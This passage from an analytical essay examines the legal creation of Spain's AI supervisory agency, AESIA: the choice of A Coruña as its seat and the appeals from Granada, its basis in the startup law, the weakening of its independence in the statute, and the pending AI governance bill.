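There were also arguments for a separate agency. Some AI systems, such as one that controls industrial machinery, are dangerous without using personal data, and checking them requires engineering and product-safety skills that a data protection authority may not have. The AEPD's shortage of staff is a weaker argument, because either option required more money and people.

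The tasks in provision 130 are a better reason for creating a new agency. Parliament wanted AESIA to help develop ENIA projects and support private entities as well as reduce risks. An independent data protection authority could hardly run parts of a government strategy and then judge the resulting systems impartially. But parliament could have left the projects with SEDIA and given supervision to the AEPD, and the clause gives no reason for having one new body do both. The AI governance bill now before parliament divides supervision between AESIA and the AEPD, so the AEPD would still do part of this work.

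## From authorization to legal existence: the seat, the startup law and the statute

The government chose AESIA's seat before the law that Article 91 requires was in place. The Council of Ministers picked A Coruña on 5 December 2022, and the startup law, which deals with AESIA in an additional provision, is dated 21 December.

| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2021 | Budget law authorizes the government to promote a law creating AESIA | – |
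| 13 September 2022 | Council of Ministers opens the procedure for choosing a seat | 8½ months |
| 5 December 2022 | Council of Ministers chooses A Coruña | 12 weeks |
| 21 December 2022 | Startup law, with additional provision 7 on AESIA | 16 days |
| 22 August 2023 | Royal decree approves the statute | 8 months |

### The seat before the law

A royal decree of March 2022 set up a competition for the seats of new state bodies, as part of a policy to spread them around the country. The Council of Ministers can open the competition before a body exists if it gives reasons and attaches a report on the body's functions and approximate staff.

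In BOE's *Orden PCM/946/2022, de 3 de octubre* (2022), the government argued that choosing AESIA's seat early would help create a centre of AI talent and innovation there and help the agency contribute to the goals of the Recovery Plan. These are reasons to choose the seat carefully, but they don't explain why the choice could not wait for the law.

On 27 September the government put the competition on an urgent track. It justified this in BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022), partly on the grounds that the budget law called for it to promote AESIA's creation during 2022. The law's additional provision 130 sets no deadline, but officials may have inferred one because a budget covers a single year.

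The government also cited the three-month deadline in the Commission's proposal. But that period would have started only when the regulation came into force, and the final AI Act allowed twelve months. A more practical reason was that the winning city could start preparing.

The December decision describes the authorization in two ways. Its background section correctly reports that parliament authorized the government to promote a law. Its legal reasoning instead describes an authorization to create the agency by preparing its statute and action plan, and doesn't mention another law. This looks like loose drafting, since the same document elsewhere refers to the agency's future creation "by law".

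When AESIA's competition opened, the government had only permission to propose a law. Two other agencies had a firmer legal basis at the same stage. The Space Agency, like AESIA, did not yet exist when its competition opened on 27 September 2022 (BOE, 2022), but parliament had authorized its creation in a law of 5 September, according to the Andalusian government's *Acuerdo de 2 de noviembre de 2022, del Consejo de Gobierno* (BOJA, 2022). For the public health agency, the law came in July 2025 and the competition in November (BOE, 2026).

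The order was lawful because the March decree allowed it, and by December it was not very risky. Spanish laws carry the date of the king's signature, which follows parliament's final vote, so the startup law had probably passed parliament or was close to passing. The risk was greater in the autumn, when cities were preparing bids for an agency that parliament could still refuse to create.

### A Coruña and the appeals from Granada

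Fourteen places applied on time. Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès applied after the deadline and blamed technical problems. The consultative commission running the competition admitted both because the government's digital service could not rule out a fault.

The economic affairs ministry assessed all sixteen bids and rated those from A Coruña, Alicante and Granada as excellent. The commission then unanimously recommended A Coruña. It praised the city's transport links, universities, AI companies and help for employees' families. The city also offered a building with five times the minimum space.

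Most of these reasons would apply to any technology body. In Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022), the government also cited research in Galicia, cooperation with northern Portugal and projects on language technology. It chose the location at least as much to help an AI industry grow as to give inspectors a place to work.

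The unanimous vote is weak evidence of impartiality, because the territorial policy minister chaired the commission and its members represented ministries. The commission also approved its opinion on the same day the Council of Ministers made its decision.

Granada's city council and the University of Granada both challenged the decision in the Supreme Court, according to BOE's *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023* (2023). An association, Juntos por Granada, also challenged it, arguing that Nadia Calviño, the economic affairs minister, who comes from A Coruña, had "induced" the choice, according to The Objective's *El TS admite el recurso de una asociación de Granada*. Her ministry had rated the bids, and she was one of the two ministers who proposed the decision. But her home town does not prove that she influenced the result, and her ministry had put Granada in the top group.

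The Supreme Court refused the city council's request for interim measures because it saw no risk of an irreversible situation, as Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia* reported. The mayor of Granada later called the court's judgment "unjust", and A Coruña kept the agency.

Choosing the seat early had led to lawsuits over the location of an agency that still had no statute, director or staff. A ruling for Granada after August 2023 would have forced the government to amend the statute, because Article 2 names the agency's city and its building, La Terraza.

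Although the seat was chosen early, the agency's move into its building was delayed. The decree approving the statute provided for the city to hand over La Terraza on the decree's approval in August 2023, but the city and the ministry did not sign the agreement until 18 June 2024 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2024). In-person work in A Coruña began on 14 February 2025, more than two years after the choice. *La AESIA comienza su actividad presencial en la ciudad de A Coruña* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025) explains that staff used another building while work on La Terraza continued.

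### Why a law on startups

The provision on AESIA went into a law whose main purpose is to help young technology companies, for instance with tax relief and simpler procedures. The government did not propose a separate law for the agency.

Convenience is the most likely reason the government used the startup bill. The bill was already in parliament, and the economic affairs ministry, which was responsible for it, would also be AESIA's parent ministry. A separate bill would have taken longer, and the government wanted to act early.

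AESIA's work has some connection to startups. AI startups may want to try out products in a regulatory sandbox, and the statute lists promoting test environments first among AESIA's tasks. But the agency would also inspect and fine these companies, so a law meant to encourage them is an odd place to provide for it.

The connection did not legally need to be strong. The limits on the contents of budget laws do not apply to ordinary laws, and in ruling 136/2011 the Constitutional Court accepted that an ordinary law may cover unrelated subjects. This largely answers the objection that José Luis Domínguez Álvarez, an administrative lawyer, had raised to using a budget law. But one of his concerns remains, because few people would look for the legal basis of an AI supervisor in a law on startups.

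Parliament probably also debated the AI agency less than it would have if it had considered the agency separately, as Provision 130 implied it later would. Members instead voted on one additional provision in a law about another subject.

### Whether provision 7 creates the agency

Official documents differ on what additional provision 7 of the startup law does. The ministry for digital transformation writes in *Orden TDF/774/2025, de 11 de julio, de delegación de competencias* (BOE, 2025) that the provision "creates" AESIA. The agency agrees in its *Normativa de aplicación*, a summary of the rules that apply to it, and adds that the provision meets the requirement of Article 91.

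The 2023 decree (BOE) treats provision 7 of the startup law as an "authorization" under which the decree itself creates the agency and approves its statute. Yet the decree's preamble also presents the startup law as meeting Article 91. Article 3 of the statute combines the two views by referring to the agency's "creation law, by virtue of the authorization" in provision 7. AESIA quoted this sentence in the *Resolución de 25 de agosto de 2025* (BOE), about six weeks after the ministry wrote that the provision creates the agency.

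The difference could matter to a company that AESIA fines. If provision 7 created the agency, the decree only had to supply its internal rules. If the provision only authorized the government to create the agency, the company could argue that the decree did what Article 91 reserves for a law, and that the agency had no valid power to fine anyone.

That argument would probably fail. Parliament also "authorized" the creation of the digital administration agency and the Space Agency, so the wording is common. It seems to come from the 2006 law on state agencies, under which parliament authorized an agency and the decree approving its statute created it. Drafters apparently kept the formula after that law was repealed. A court would probably also consider more than the wording and check whether parliament had settled the matters that Article 91 reserves for a law, such as the agency's aims and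 parent ministry.

The wording also affects when the agency began to exist legally. On the ministry's reading, AESIA has existed since December 2022, though it then had no organs to act through. Under the decree's wording, it has existed since the decree came into force in September 2023.

Provision 130 had left the power to impose penalties to a later law. According to the ministry, provision 7 of the startup law gives AESIA powers to inspect and penalize when applying Spanish and EU rules on the safe and trustworthy use of AI. If that description is accurate, this was the startup law's main addition to the 2021 authorization, and a decree alone could not have made it.

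Under Spanish law, a supervisor can punish only offences that a law defines. In December 2022 the AI Act was still a proposal, so AESIA had powers, but the rules it was meant to enforce were not yet law.

### From "full independence" to "technical independence"

The government put the decree on an urgent track on 13 June 2023, again citing the coming EU regulation. By the time it approved the decree on 22 August, Spain had held a general election and had a caretaker government. A caretaker government must limit itself to routine business, except in urgent matters or for reasons of general interest.

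The statute provides for "technical independence", based on the qualities of the staff, rather than the "full organic and functional independence" promised in provision 130. It also provides that the agency will act with "full autonomy" in carrying out its functions.

The agency's structure gives the parent ministry control of the governing council, which has nine members:

- the president, who is always the Secretary of State in charge of SEDIA;
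- the agency's director;
- four representatives of the parent ministry;
- one representative each from the finance and industry ministries;
- one AI expert, whom the AI Advisory Council and a standing committee on digitalization jointly propose.

The president and the four representatives make up a majority, so the parent ministry can win a vote even if everyone else opposes it. The minister also appoints every member except the president. The council appoints and dismisses the director, but only on the president's proposal. The president can issue the resolutions and guidelines that the agency's work requires.

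It is hard to call this organic independence. The case for functional independence is stronger, because "full autonomy" could mean that staff decide individual cases on their merits. But the article on independence does not forbid instructions from the president.

AESIA also depended on the ministry for money at first. The ministry's budget was to cover the agency's spending until a law approved the agency's own budget, and parliament passed no new budget law for 2024 or 2025.

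A critic could argue that the decree broke the promise in provision 130, since a decree ranks below a law. The government could reasonably reply that provision 130 described an agency that a later law was supposed to create, and that the later law takes precedence. The ministry's description of provision 7 mentions the agency's assets and powers but not its independence, which suggests that the promise did not carry over. Even so, the government had repeated the promise in December 2022, when it announced that AESIA would have "autonomy" and "independence".

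Critics outside parliament had raised a related concern. In September 2022, civil-society organizations sent a letter about the government's plans. In February 2023, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit that studies automated decision-making, criticized the planned agency as friendly to industry, with little room for civil society.

The statute only partly addressed this criticism. Its aims include advising the public and protecting against discrimination, and the council can set up working groups of independent experts. But the statute reserves no council seat for consumer groups, trade unions or people affected by AI systems. The expert on the council represents the AI "ecosystem", which could include both companies and their critics.

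The list of tasks also supports AlgorithmWatch's point about industry. It includes stimulating the market, promoting cooperation between the public and private sectors, and creating a voluntary certification scheme that avoids "overregulation". Supervising compliance with the law is eleventh of twelve. The order is weak evidence of priorities, but much more of the list is about promotion than enforcement.

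The final AI Act requires national authorities to be independent but does not forbid a government official from chairing one, so AESIA's structure may well comply. Its independence would be tested most by a case about an AI system that its own ministry had paid for or used.

### First in the EU, but at what?

When the competition for the seat opened, the government announced that Spain would become the first EU country with a state agency for supervising AI, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial. In its press release of 5 December 2022, the government made the claim twice, once in the present tense and once in the future. The future tense was correct, because by that day Spain had authorized the agency and chosen its city, but the startup law was not yet in force.

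AESIA can plausibly be called the first separate state agency devoted to supervising AI. Calling it the first public body with a team for such work is less convincing, because the Dutch data protection authority opened a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms in January 2023, seven months before Spain approved AESIA's statute.

Creating an agency early did not let Spain enforce the AI Act before other member states could. In the preamble to the 2023 decree, the government explained that supervision would be voluntary until the EU rules applied, and would work through quality seals. The Act's bans began to apply in every member state in February 2025, and its rules on national authorities and most penalties followed in August 2025.

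The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and left them to set their own rules on penalties. Spain planned to do much of this through its AI governance bill, which the government sent to Congress in May 2026. It is an organic bill, so it needs an absolute majority there. The bill went to committee in June, ten months after the deadline.

The bill would designate the notifying and market surveillance authorities, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital. Existing authorities would remain responsible for products such as machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices, so AESIA, the first agency of its kind, would not supervise all AI in Spain.

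The bill would also fill the gap in AESIA's power to impose penalties. According to the AEPD's report on the bill, one chapter classifies offences and sets out penalties and procedures. Another provision would let AESIA copy, store and machine-read copyrighted works in its supervisory proceedings, as long as it did not distribute them. In 2021 parliament had described all of these powers only as "administrative powers", and four and a half years later it was still considering the offences that AESIA could punish.
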